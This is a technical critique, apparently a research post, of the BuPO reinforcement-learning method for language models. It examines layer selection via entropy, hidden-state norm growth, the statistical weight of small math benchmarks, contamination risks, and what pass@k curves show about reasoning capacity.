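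On Qwen3-8B, BuPO scored 66.36% with layer 6, but only 53.56% and 60.66% with the two alternative layers. Ordinary GRPO scored 64.23%, so BuPO with either alternative did worse than GRPO. The scores of both OctoThinker models also depended heavily on the layer.

These results are a good reason not to pick a layer at random, but they are weaker evidence for the entropy rule itself. Both Qwen models have 36 layers, the same three-region pattern and the same boundary, yet changing the layer barely affects one model's score and lowers the other's by almost 13 points. The entropy pattern doesn't predict that difference. The alternative layers tested on Qwen3-4B were also far from the boundary. If layer 4 or layer 10 worked as well as layer 6, it would be enough to train an early layer, and the exact point where the entropy change crosses zero wouldn't matter. Comparing neighboring layers would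 test this.

The diagnostic takes 209 seconds, about 0.4% of the 13.2 hours needed for training. Finding the best layer by trial and error would take a full training run for each candidate.

### Longer vectors give lower entropy

If a hidden state doubles in length without changing direction, every logit computed from it doubles. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between logits also double, so the softmax produces more extreme probabilities and entropy falls.

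With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.832. Multiplying the logits by 0.1 raises it to 1.095, just below the maximum of 1.099 for three tokens. Multiplying them by 5 lowers it to 0.041. The same thing happens with any set of logits that aren't all equal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) includes a proof for attention scores, which go through the same softmax. In terms of a scaling factor $c$ applied to logits $z$, the result is

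$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,\mathrm{Var}(z),$$

where the variance is taken under the current probabilities. It can't be negative, so entropy can only fall as $c$ grows.

The final normalization normally removes this effect by rescaling the last hidden state to a standard size, but BuPO's readouts leave this step out. So even the last layer's readout is not the final policy, and its near-zero entropy may overstate how certain the model is about the next token.

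The effect would be unimportant if hidden states had about the same length at every layer, but they don't. Adding a vector $f$ to the residual stream $h$ changes its squared length according to

$$\|h+f\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|f\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot f,$$

so the stream gets longer unless $f$ points back against it strongly enough. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as a geometric bias toward growth. For GPT-2's largest version, the post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports an average increase of about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to roughly eightfold over 48 layers. The favored explanation there is that normalization makes old information hard to cancel but easy to drown out with something slightly larger.

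Growth is much greater in the models that matter here. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) gives the length of hidden states averaged over examples of a concept:

| Model | First layer | Last layer | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 670 | 90× |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,453 | 139× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93 | 136× |
| Gemma2-2B | 90 | 424 | 5× |

The amount of growth depends on where one measures it. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports only 4.4-fold growth over the layers it analyzed in the base version of Qwen3-8B. But a 90-fold increase alone would be enough to produce the general pattern. In the three-token example, raising the scale from 0.1 to 9 lowers the entropy from 1.095 to about 0.001 without changing what the vector predicts.

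The length of the hidden states might also explain part of the contrast between Qwen and Llama. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same growth factor, but Llama's hidden states are about fifteen times shorter at both ends of the network. If the two models' unembedding vectors have similar lengths, Llama's logits would stay small, and its readouts nearly uniform, until late in the network. This is a conjecture, since the lengths of the unembedding vectors matter just as much and the hidden states also change direction. Gemma would be a useful test because its hidden states grow so little that a steep fall in its entropy would need another explanation.

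A longer vector also doesn't necessarily mean a more confident prediction. *LayerRoPE* (2026) interprets the growth in length as a signal, learned through the gains in the network's normalization layers, that gives each layer its position in the stack. Belrose and colleagues found that two coordinates introduced at layer 4 of Pythia-12B dominate the variation in its hidden states. A few large coordinates like these can add a lot of length without carrying much information about the next token.

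### The boundary can move without the model changing

The problem is worse for entropy change than for entropy, because the formula normalizes a module's input but not its output. Suppose the normalized input to a feed-forward module gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, with entropy 0.832, and the module's output gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with entropy 1.095. The change is +0.263, so the layer counts as exploratory. If the output vector were fifty times as long, its logits would be 10, 5 and 0, and the change would be −0.791. The layer would then count as convergent, although the output would still rank the tokens in the same order.

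We can move the boundary without changing the model's behavior. In Qwen3-8B, which has separate input and output embeddings, suppose we multiply the input embeddings and the output of every attention and feed-forward module by the same factor. This scales every hidden state by that factor. But each module reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, as does the final policy, so the factor cancels and the model writes the same text, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero.

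The entropy changes depend on the constant. With a small enough constant, every feed-forward output gives a nearly uniform distribution, every change is positive, and the rule selects the last layer. With a large enough constant, the distributions are so concentrated that every change is negative and the rule selects nothing. The boundary layer therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that has no effect on the model's output.

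Without further evidence, the sign of the entropy change therefore can't be treated as a measure of whether a layer explores or converges. In a real model, though, training sets the scale, so it isn't arbitrary and could still be informative. For example, the length of a module's output vector affects how much the module can change the residual stream.

### Does adding normalization help?

Tan and colleagues give two practical reasons for leaving normalization out. It made the entropy curves less stable and harder to interpret, and in an ablation, BuPO scored lower when the internal layer policy included it.

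The ablation is a good reason to train the unnormalized readout, but it doesn't show what the entropy of that readout means. Normalization changes the training signal as well as the measurement. It largely prevents the optimizer from sharpening a layer's predictions just by increasing the norm of the hidden state, and it makes the size of the gradient depend on the norm before normalization. The two versions could easily need different learning rates or numbers of training steps.

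The argument from stability is weaker. In the Qwen and Llama models, the norm of the hidden states grows steadily with depth, which would give the unnormalized curves a smooth downward trend regardless of what the layers compute. Normalization would remove that trend and expose any irregularities it hid, so the less regular curve could be the more accurate one.

Normalizing a single module's output can make a negligible contribution look like a confident prediction, because it scales the output up to the size of other modules' outputs even when the module adds almost nothing to the stream. A better option might be to divide each output by the factor that the final normalization uses at that token. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant would then have no effect, and a small contribution would still look small.

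Normalized entropies do contain useful information. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured them at the same three places, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained a small classifier on them to detect hallucinated answers. Given one hallucinated and one supported answer, the classifier would rank them correctly 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. The entropies from all three places contributed. This is compatible with what Tan and colleagues saw, because a classifier can use an irregular curve. Yang and colleagues also interpret a module's readout more carefully, as the preference of one contribution rather than a prediction in its own right.

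The tuned lens would help because its learned correction for each layer adjusts both the length of a hidden state and its coordinates, while normalization corrects only the length. Belrose and colleagues found that its predictions get steadily closer to the final distribution with each layer. A lens fitted to LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model trained from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of additional error, so one lens might work throughout a BuPO run with little refitting.

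A tuned lens would show whether Qwen3's predictions narrow gradually while Llama's narrow late, or whether this apparent contrast comes mostly from the scale and coordinates of their hidden states. Lopardo and colleagues have already fitted tuned lenses to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so the Qwen3 half of the comparison needs no new training. A tuned lens wouldn't measure the distribution that IPA trains, because IPA computes that distribution without the lens's learned correction.

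## How much accuracy is gained, and is learning faster?

Tan and colleagues trained four models with BuPO and compared each with the same model trained by ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps. BuPO's average score across four mathematics benchmarks was higher on every model, by 1.0 to 3.7 points, though on some models that lead depends on very few problems. The experiments measured accuracy at the end of training, not how quickly the models reached it.

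### The main results

All four benchmarks consist of competition problems with checkable answers. MATH500 has 500 problems from the MATH test set, and AMC23 has 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 each, from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, which are harder. A model's answers vary between attempts, so Tan and colleagues sample 16 answers to each problem (32 on the AIME sets) and report the share that are correct, a measure called Avg@K.

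Besides GRPO, they compare BuPO with PPO and two other methods, RLOO and Reinforce++, which differ from GRPO mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages. These are the averages over the four benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | BuPO | Gain over GRPO | Gain over best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.44 | 55.08 | 58.51 | +3.43 | +3.29 (PPO) |
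| Qwen3-8B | 48.49 | 64.23 | 66.36 | +2.13 | +2.13 (GRPO) |
| OctoThinker-3B | 1.68 | 18.58 | 19.59 | +1.01 | +1.01 (GRPO) |
| OctoThinker-8B | 3.75 | 24.11 | 27.79 | +3.68 | +1.36 (Reinforce++) |

BuPO's gains over GRPO are modest compared with GRPO's own gains over the untrained model, except on Qwen3-4B. On that model, GRPO adds 7.6 points and BuPO adds another 3.4, which increases the improvement by about 45%. The increase is about 14% on Qwen3-8B and about 6% on OctoThinker-3B.

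The largest of the four gains, on OctoThinker-8B, shrinks to 1.36 points when BuPO is compared with Reinforce++ instead of GRPO. Reinforce++ is an inconsistent baseline, though, and on Qwen3-4B it scored 45.03%, which is worse than no training. Tan and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for every method, so part of the difference between methods may come from how well those settings suit each one. They also compared several layers and several lengths of the first phase on the same four benchmarks. If those scores influenced the final settings, BuPO had a small advantage that the baselines didn't have.

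The gains over GRPO are uneven across the benchmarks:

| Model | AMC23 | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +4.21 | +2.49 | +4.69 | +2.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.28 | −0.29 | +4.58 | +0.84 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 0.00 | +3.72 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | +2.82 | +5.16 | +2.19 | +4.58 |

(For Qwen3-8B on AIME25, the paper prints a gain of 0.76, but the two scores, 34.38 and 33.54, differ by 0.84.)

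BuPO has the best score of any method in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ties with GRPO in one, OctoThinker-3B on AMC23. It scores lower than GRPO on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B (87.76% against 88.05%), lower than Reinforce++ on AIME24 with OctoThinker-8B (4.69% against 7.72%), and lower than RLOO on AIME24 with OctoThinker-3B (0.63% against 2.19%), although both scores in that last comparison are so low that the ranking hardly matters.

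BuPO beats GRPO on average for all four models, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen. It also wins 13 of the individual comparisons and loses one, which would be very unlikely if each were a separate coin flip. Counting models is more cautious, because the four results for each model come from the same trained weights and tend to rise and fall together.

The average also gives each benchmark equal weight regardless of size, so one AIME problem moves it by 0.83 points and one MATH500 problem by 0.05. If all 600 problems are weighted equally instead, the gain falls to 2.7 points on Qwen3-4B and about 0.2 on Qwen3-8B, but rises to 3.1 on OctoThinker-3B and 4.8 on OctoThinker-8B. Neither weighting is the right one. Equal weight per problem makes MATH500 dominate, and the Qwen models already get more than 80% of that benchmark right. Still, the Qwen3-8B gain clearly comes mainly from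 the small, hard benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues also tested BuPO outside the training domain, where it beat GRPO by 1.83 and 0.62 points. Both gains are smaller than the average gain in mathematics on either Qwen model. This is some evidence that BuPO's advantage isn't confined to competition problems and doesn't come at the expense of other abilities. However, a difference of 0.62 points would mean little by itself unless the error bars were tight.

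### How few problems the AIME gains involve

AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The BuPO version of Qwen3-4B gave 354 correct answers out of 960, and the GRPO version gave 309, so BuPO's gain is 4.69 points. A model would gain about the same amount by going from never solving to always solving one and a half problems.

At the bottom of the scale, the numbers become tiny. OctoThinker-3B's gain on AIME25 comes from four correct answers in 960 instead of one.

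Small benchmarks like these have misled researchers before. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that a model's score with one attempt per problem varied between evaluation runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. When they re-evaluated several published methods under the same conditions, reinforcement learning gave little or no statistically significant improvement on models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although it did help Qwen2.5-Math base models.

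Tan and colleagues largely avoid this issue because they evaluate BuPO with 16 or 32 answers per problem, more than the minimum of ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging. But scores also vary for other reasons. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-evaluation, moving one model between computing clusters changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points, so methods should be compared on the same hardware and software.

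The sampling temperature also complicates the comparison. Tan and colleagues evaluate every model at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would concentrate them on the most likely tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature for each model, because a single setting can favor one model over another. BuPO and GRPO leave models with different amounts of randomness in their output, so the gap at 1.0 could shrink or grow if each model were tested at its own best temperature.

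### Why more answers don't replace more problems

The point of a benchmark is to estimate how well a model would do on similar problems that aren't in it. Suppose the $n$ problems are a random draw from a large pool, and let $p_j$ be the model's chance of solving problem $j$. With $K$ answers to each problem, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j(1-p_j)\big]}{nK}.$$

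A larger $K$ shrinks only the second term, which comes from luck in sampling the answers. The first term comes from luck in which problems are on the test.

For example, suppose a model solves a third of the pool's problems 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Its true accuracy is 36.7%, close to Qwen3-4B's AIME24 score after BuPO. On a test of 30 problems drawn from the pool, random variation in the model's answers contributes a standard error of 5.5 points with one answer per problem, and about 1 point with 32. The random choice of problems contributes 6.9 points in both cases.

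That overstates the uncertainty in BuPO's gain, because BuPO and GRPO are tested on the same 30 problems and an easy set helps both. The uncertainty depends on how much the gain varies from problem to problem. If the chance of solving every problem rose by 4.69 points, the choice of problems would add no uncertainty. But if three problems improved by 47 points each and the other 27 didn't change, the average gain would be the same with a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a different set of 30 problems could show half the gain or none. The published tables contain only averages, so telling these two cases apart would require the scores for individual problems.

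Other experiments suggest that gains do vary a lot between sets of AIME problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on four years of AIME, with 30 problems a year and 16 answers to each:

| AIME year | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7.08 | 15.21 | +8.13 |
| 2023 | 10.63 | 16.04 | +5.41 |
| 2024 | 12.50 | 23.13 | +10.63 |
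| 2025 | 9.79 | 22.92 | +13.13 |

Every row compares the same two models, yet the gain in 2025 is more than twice the gain in 2023. Chance may not explain all of this, since the years may differ in difficulty or in how much of the material the model had seen. The gap between an untrained and a trained model is also larger than the gap between two training methods, so it can vary more. Even so, a difference of a few points between two methods on one year's AIME is weak evidence of how they will compare on the next year's.

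### Three training runs

Chance also affects training. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds go through the training problems in a different order and sample different answers, so they end with different weights. Tan and colleagues report a separate set of results with three training seeds, which is more than many papers in the field do. Repeating the training helps show whether a gain is typical of the method or came from one good run. It doesn't show how much the gain depends on the choice of test problems, because every run is tested on the same ones.

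Three runs also give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. If two methods have three runs each, with a standard deviation of 1 point for each method, a standard $t$-test requires a gap of about 2.3 points between their averages for significance at the 5% level. With ten runs each, a gap of 0.94 points would be enough.

The multi-seed results don't always match the main table. The most extreme case is OctoThinker-3B on AIME25, where BuPO scores 0.42% in the main table (4 correct answers out of 960) and 3.86% in the multi-seed table (about 37). If 3.86% is the average of three runs, and the run in the main table is one of them, the other two must have averaged about 5.6%. Otherwise, something about the training or evaluation changed between the two tables. Either way, the 3.4-point discrepancy is more than ten times the 0.32-point gain in the main table for this model and benchmark.

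The revised layer-26 score on Qwen3-4B is a similar reason for caution, since the 1.7-point change is half of BuPO's lead over GRPO on that model. That lead is still the most convincing of the four because it appears on every benchmark and depends little on how the benchmarks are weighted. The gains on Qwen3-8B and OctoThinker-3B are small enough that I would not be surprised if a rerun erased them.

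### Does BuPO learn faster?

A method can be called faster if it reaches a given accuracy with fewer sampled answers, fewer tokens, or fewer hours on the same hardware. A higher score after the same number of steps does not imply any of these.

The main experiments compare scores at equal steps. On Qwen3-4B, BuPO and GRPO each sample 307,200 answers over 300 steps, and BuPO ends 3.43 points higher, but this doesn't show when it passed GRPO's final score. It may have done so at step 100, with a third as many answers, or at step 290, with almost as many. BuPO could even have been slower than GRPO for much of the run, since its first 30 steps don't train the final policy directly.

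Tan and colleagues argue that training a lower layer early gives the model a better foundation for later learning. Their evidence is final scores and entropy curves from training, which don't measure how many answers, tokens or hours the model needs to reach a fixed accuracy. The main results therefore don't show that BuPO is more sample-efficient.

Counting tokens could change the comparison in either direction, because a model that writes longer answers uses more computation per answer. In these experiments, answers from the Qwen models can be up to 7,168 tokens long.

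BuPO can save some training time in its first phase, when the optimizer can skip back-propagation through the layers above the trained one. On Qwen3-4B, this phase is only a tenth of the run. If all steps take about the same time, it lasts 1.3 of the 13.2 hours, and the saving must be well under 1.3 hours because the model still has to generate its answers with all its layers. In the OctoThinker models, BuPO trains the second-to-last layer, so there is almost nothing to skip.

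Sample efficiency would be fairly simple to measure. One would fix a target in advance, such as GRPO's final 55.08% on Qwen3-4B, evaluate both methods about every ten steps, and record how many answers each had sampled when it reached the target and stayed there. Staying there matters because accuracy is noisy, and a method can reach the target early by luck. Longer runs would also help. BuPO's lead may be temporary if GRPO is still improving at step 300, but if GRPO has leveled off, BuPO has reached an accuracy that GRPO might never reach.

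### Had the models seen the problems before?

Benchmark problems and their solutions circulate on the web, and models train on web text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether they completed the rest word for word. These are the shares of exact completions, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
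| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain without memorization, since the problems were missing their endings.

Memorization can distort the effects of training as well as the starting score. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Part of their explanation is that GRPO's clip lets updates keep strengthening tokens that already have a high probability, including the answer to a memorized problem. A token with probability 0.85, for example,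 would have to reach 1.02 before the upper limit took effect, which is impossible.

BuPO's experiments use Qwen3, not Qwen2.5, but Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in Qwen3. Qwen3's training data may also include AIME25 problems, because the contest took place in February 2025, a few months after Qwen2.5's release but before Qwen3's.

Contamination doesn't by itself explain BuPO's lead, because the GRPO and BuPO versions start from the same weights, and so with the same memorized answers. It would explain the lead only if hidden-layer training made those answers easier to retrieve, in which case the gains should be largest on the older benchmarks. Both Qwen models do gain more on AIME24 than on AIME25 (4.69 against 2.30 points, and 4.58 against 0.84), but each AIME set has 30 problems, so the pattern could be chance. Qwen3-8B also gains nothing on MATH500, the benchmark with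 the strongest signs of memorization in Qwen2.5.

The OctoThinker models provide a partial check on whether memorization explains the gains, because they are built on Llama, and the Llama model that Wu and colleagues tested showed little memorization. OctoThinker-8B gains more on AIME25 than on AIME24, the reverse of the Qwen pattern. But the OctoThinker models' extra pre-training could have exposed them to problems from the benchmarks.

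Contamination can also enter during reinforcement learning, if test problems are among the training questions. *DeepMath-103K* describes its dataset, the source of BuPO's training problems, as decontaminated, so this is probably the smaller risk here. Such leaks are hard to detect afterwards. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in a model's hidden states. It blanks out key information in a problem and measures how far the hidden states shift at every layer, compared with similar problems. It also measures the direction of the shift and how much the states vary when the problem is reworded. Problems from the training set tend to produce larger shifts when information is missing and less variation when reworded.

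The test covered three models, using 30 problems from each model's reinforcement learning data and 30 from AIME 2026. Given one problem of each kind, the method would pick out the training problem 80% of the time for LIMR, 63% for Eurus and 54% for Olmo, compared with 50% for guessing. For Eurus, an existing method that uses only the model's output did better, at 70%. All the unseen problems come from AIME 2026, so the method may also be detecting differences between that contest and other competition problems.

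Applying this method to BuPO would need extra care, because hidden-layer training could change the measurements even if no problems had leaked. Gwak and colleagues found that contaminated problems stood out most around layers 7 to 9, just above the layer that BuPO trains in the Qwen models. However, the method compares each problem with clean problems in the same model, which should remove changes that affect all problems equally.

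It would be easier to avoid old benchmarks altogether. AIME 2026 took place after Qwen3's release, so the Qwen3 models can't have seen its problems in pre-training. Wu and colleagues' generator can produce as many new arithmetic problems as needed, which would also remove most of the uncertainty that comes from small test sets. However, long arithmetic is a much narrower skill than competition mathematics.

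### Scale and replication

The four trained models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues measured entropy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but didn't train it with BuPO. The larger Qwen model gained less than the smaller one, while the larger OctoThinker model gained more, so the results don't suggest a trend with size.

The Qwen runs also use non-thinking mode, so it is still unknown whether BuPO would help the same models when they reason at length before answering. This matters because people normally use such models that way on hard mathematics.

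No independent group appears to have published a replication. The public code makes one easier to attempt. At 13.2 hours per run, repeating the Qwen3-4B comparison with five seeds for each of the two methods would take about 132 hours on similar hardware.

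## Do the gains hold when a model gets many attempts?

The Avg@K gains are improvements in average accuracy on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@k matters in practice when a program can check answers, because a system can then generate hundreds and keep one that passes. Researchers also use it to estimate which problems a model can solve at all.

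BuPO beats GRPO at almost every $k$ from 1 to 256. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that BuPO improves the model's reasoning capacity, but the curves don't establish that, because at large $k$ they depend on very rare correct answers, and a claim about new capacity needs a comparison with the untrained model.

### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

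$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Since $p$ is unknown, evaluators sample $n$ answers and count the $c$ correct ones. Putting $c/n$ into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain at least one correct answer:

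$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Tan and colleagues use $n = 300$. With so few answers beyond the 256 needed, one correct answer is nearly enough for full marks:

| Correct answers out of 300 | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.104 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.152 | 0.997 |

The estimator is right on average but very noisy for a single problem. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer is 1 in 300 per attempt, which makes the true pass@256 about 57%. In 37% of evaluations, none of the 300 answers will be correct and the problem will score zero. In the rest, it will score at least 85.3%. A score of zero is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem, because at 95% confidence the success rate could still be as high as about 1% per attempt.

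Neither GRPO nor IPA trains for pass@k, since both reward each answer separately, so any effect of BuPO on pass@256 is a side effect. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the gradient of pass@k is the single-attempt gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves the problem in one attempt. For $k=256$, this factor is about 109 when the model solves a problem once in 300 attempts, and practically zero when it solves the problem once in ten. A method that trained directly for pass@256 would therefore concentrate on problems that the model almost never solves.

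### BuPO's results

Tan and colleagues averaged pass@k over the same four mathematics benchmarks as in the main results. BuPO beat GRPO at every $k$ on Qwen3-8B and both OctoThinker models. At $k=256$, it led by 7.48 points on OctoThinker-3B and 7.93 on OctoThinker-8B, compared with single-attempt leads of 1.01 and 3.68 points. On Qwen3-4B, it led at every $k$ except 256.

A tiny increase in a model's chance of solving problems it rarely solves is enough to produce a lead that grows with $k$, so such a lead doesn't necessarily mean the model has new abilities. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 1 in 300 to 1.3 in 300, single-attempt accuracy on that problem rises by 0.1 percentage points and pass@256 by almost 10.

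OctoThinker-3B's AIME25 result shows how large this effect could be. If each model had the same chance of success on all 30 problems, BuPO's 4 correct answers out of 960 would imply a pass@256 of about 66%, and GRPO's 1 would imply about 23%. That gap would add 10.6 points to the four-benchmark average, more than the reported lead. But if all of BuPO's correct answers were to one problem, both models would have a pass@256 of about 3%. The averages are the same in both cases, so the number of correct answers for each problem would be more informative than the curves.

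BuPO's single-attempt gain is most convincing on Qwen3-4B, but its lead on that model disappears at $k=256$. We would expect this if BuPO mainly made it more likely to find solutions that GRPO could also find. However, the estimate is least reliable at $k=256$.

Tan and colleagues compare BuPO only with GRPO when they describe the curves. Suppose the untrained model solved 80% of problems within 256 attempts, GRPO 70% and BuPO 78%. BuPO would beat GRPO by 8 points because it lost less during training, but it would still solve fewer problems than the untrained model. To show that BuPO makes new problems solvable, its curve would have to stay above the untrained model's at large $k$. This comparison matters because ordinary reinforcement learning often fails that test.

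### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at $k=1$, but the original models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

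For any one problem, a higher $p$ always means a higher pass@k, so the curves can cross only because the score averages over problems. Suppose one model solves problem A 90% of the time and never solves problem B, while a second model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 45% and the second scores 16%. With 256 attempts, the first scores 50% and the second almost 100%.

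Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On AIME24, the problems that the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the original solved. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the original model, and found that the original was already likely to write them. That measurement covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

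Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including GRPO and the other three baselines from BuPO's experiments, in a setup close to BuPO's. Pass@1 and pass@256 varied only slightly between the algorithms. If BuPO's leads of 7 to 8 points at $k=256$ hold up, they would be unusually large for a change of training objective, though Yue and colleagues used a different model and different problems.

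Training on a stronger model's answers did raise the whole curve above the original's. IPA's imitation component brings an early layer closer to the model's own final policy, so it doesn't have the advantage of learning from a stronger model.

One reason coverage can fall is that GRPO learns only from the answers it samples. If the model solves a problem once in 300 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 2.6% chance of including a correct one. In BuPO's Qwen3-4B run, each training problem comes up seven or eight times, so at that rate about four in five such problems would never produce a correct answer. IPA uses the same groups and advantages, so it has the same limitation.

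*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses concentrate on these problems, which the original model solves so rarely that a small group of sampled attempts will usually contain no correct solution. In a study of 3,000 prompts, the model stopped solving some of them after ordinary GRPO training. A modified method, which kept the model close to its original distribution on risky prompts, preserved the rare correct solutions.

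Other researchers have tried to get past this limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs some external structure before rewards can teach a model anything about problems it never solves. In *Buffer Matters*, Wan and colleagues (2026) revisit difficult problems and reuse good answers from earlier in training. They report solving 40.7% of the problems that the original models consistently fail. This evidence is weaker if the original models had only a few attempts, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row.

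Longer training may also matter. ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve, with the largest gains where the original model was weak. But in Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 kept falling as training went on. BuPO's runs, at 300 steps, were too short to test whether its effect on coverage would last.

### Changing the mix of strategies

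The most detailed recent evidence suggests that both sides are partly right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO on mathematics problems, then sampled up to 1,024 answers per test problem. The most common result was higher single-attempt accuracy and lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But pass@1024 rose for both models on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved before training. Qwen's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, and its single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma's pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, although its single-attempt accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

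Their explanation is that training changes how often a model chooses each of its strategies. In a simplified mathematical model, training eventually removes the strategies that the training problems don't favor and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

To see how this can raise pass@k, suppose a model chooses among three strategies with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and training removes the first. The probabilities of the other two rise to 0.99 and 0.01. If a test problem needs the third strategy, and that strategy always works, pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%, although the model has learned nothing new. The model can no longer solve problems that need the first strategy.

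Cheng and colleagues found something like the second case in programming. One problem required summing the differences between all pairs in a long list. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once with an efficient method based on sorting. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow.

They also used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

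Even with 1,024 attempts, small benchmarks give unclear results. After mathematics training, Qwen solved 25 AIME24 problems, down from 27, and 25 AIME25 problems, up from 23. These changes came from four problems, and for three of them the difference was between zero correct answers and one to three. Neither change was statistically significant ($p = 0.5$). BuPO's results at $k=256$ call for at least as much caution, since its evaluation uses two of the same benchmarks and fewer than a third as many answers per problem.

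So even if the BuPO-trained model's curve were above the untrained model's, that would not show whether it had learned new ways to solve problems or only used rare ones more often. A useful next step would be to give the untrained model several thousand more attempts at the problems that only the BuPO-trained model solves, and to measure the probability it assigns to the BuPO-trained model's solutions.

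### Lucky guesses and randomness

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model can often rule out most numbers, and if it narrows the answer down to 100 equally likely candidates, its chance rises to 92%.

Guessing matters most for the weakest models. Before training, OctoThinker-8B gave one correct AIME25 answer in 960, about the rate expected from random guessing. The GRPO version of OctoThinker-3B did no better. BuPO's largest pass@256 leads, 7 to 8 points, are also on the OctoThinker models.

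More random output can raise pass@k in the same way. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero at every $k$, but one that spreads its answers over many numbers will sometimes hit the right one. This could favor BuPO, because Tan and colleagues found that it raised the entropy of all four models' output early in training. But extra randomness alone wouldn't easily explain why BuPO also leads on single attempts, where randomness would normally be a disadvantage.

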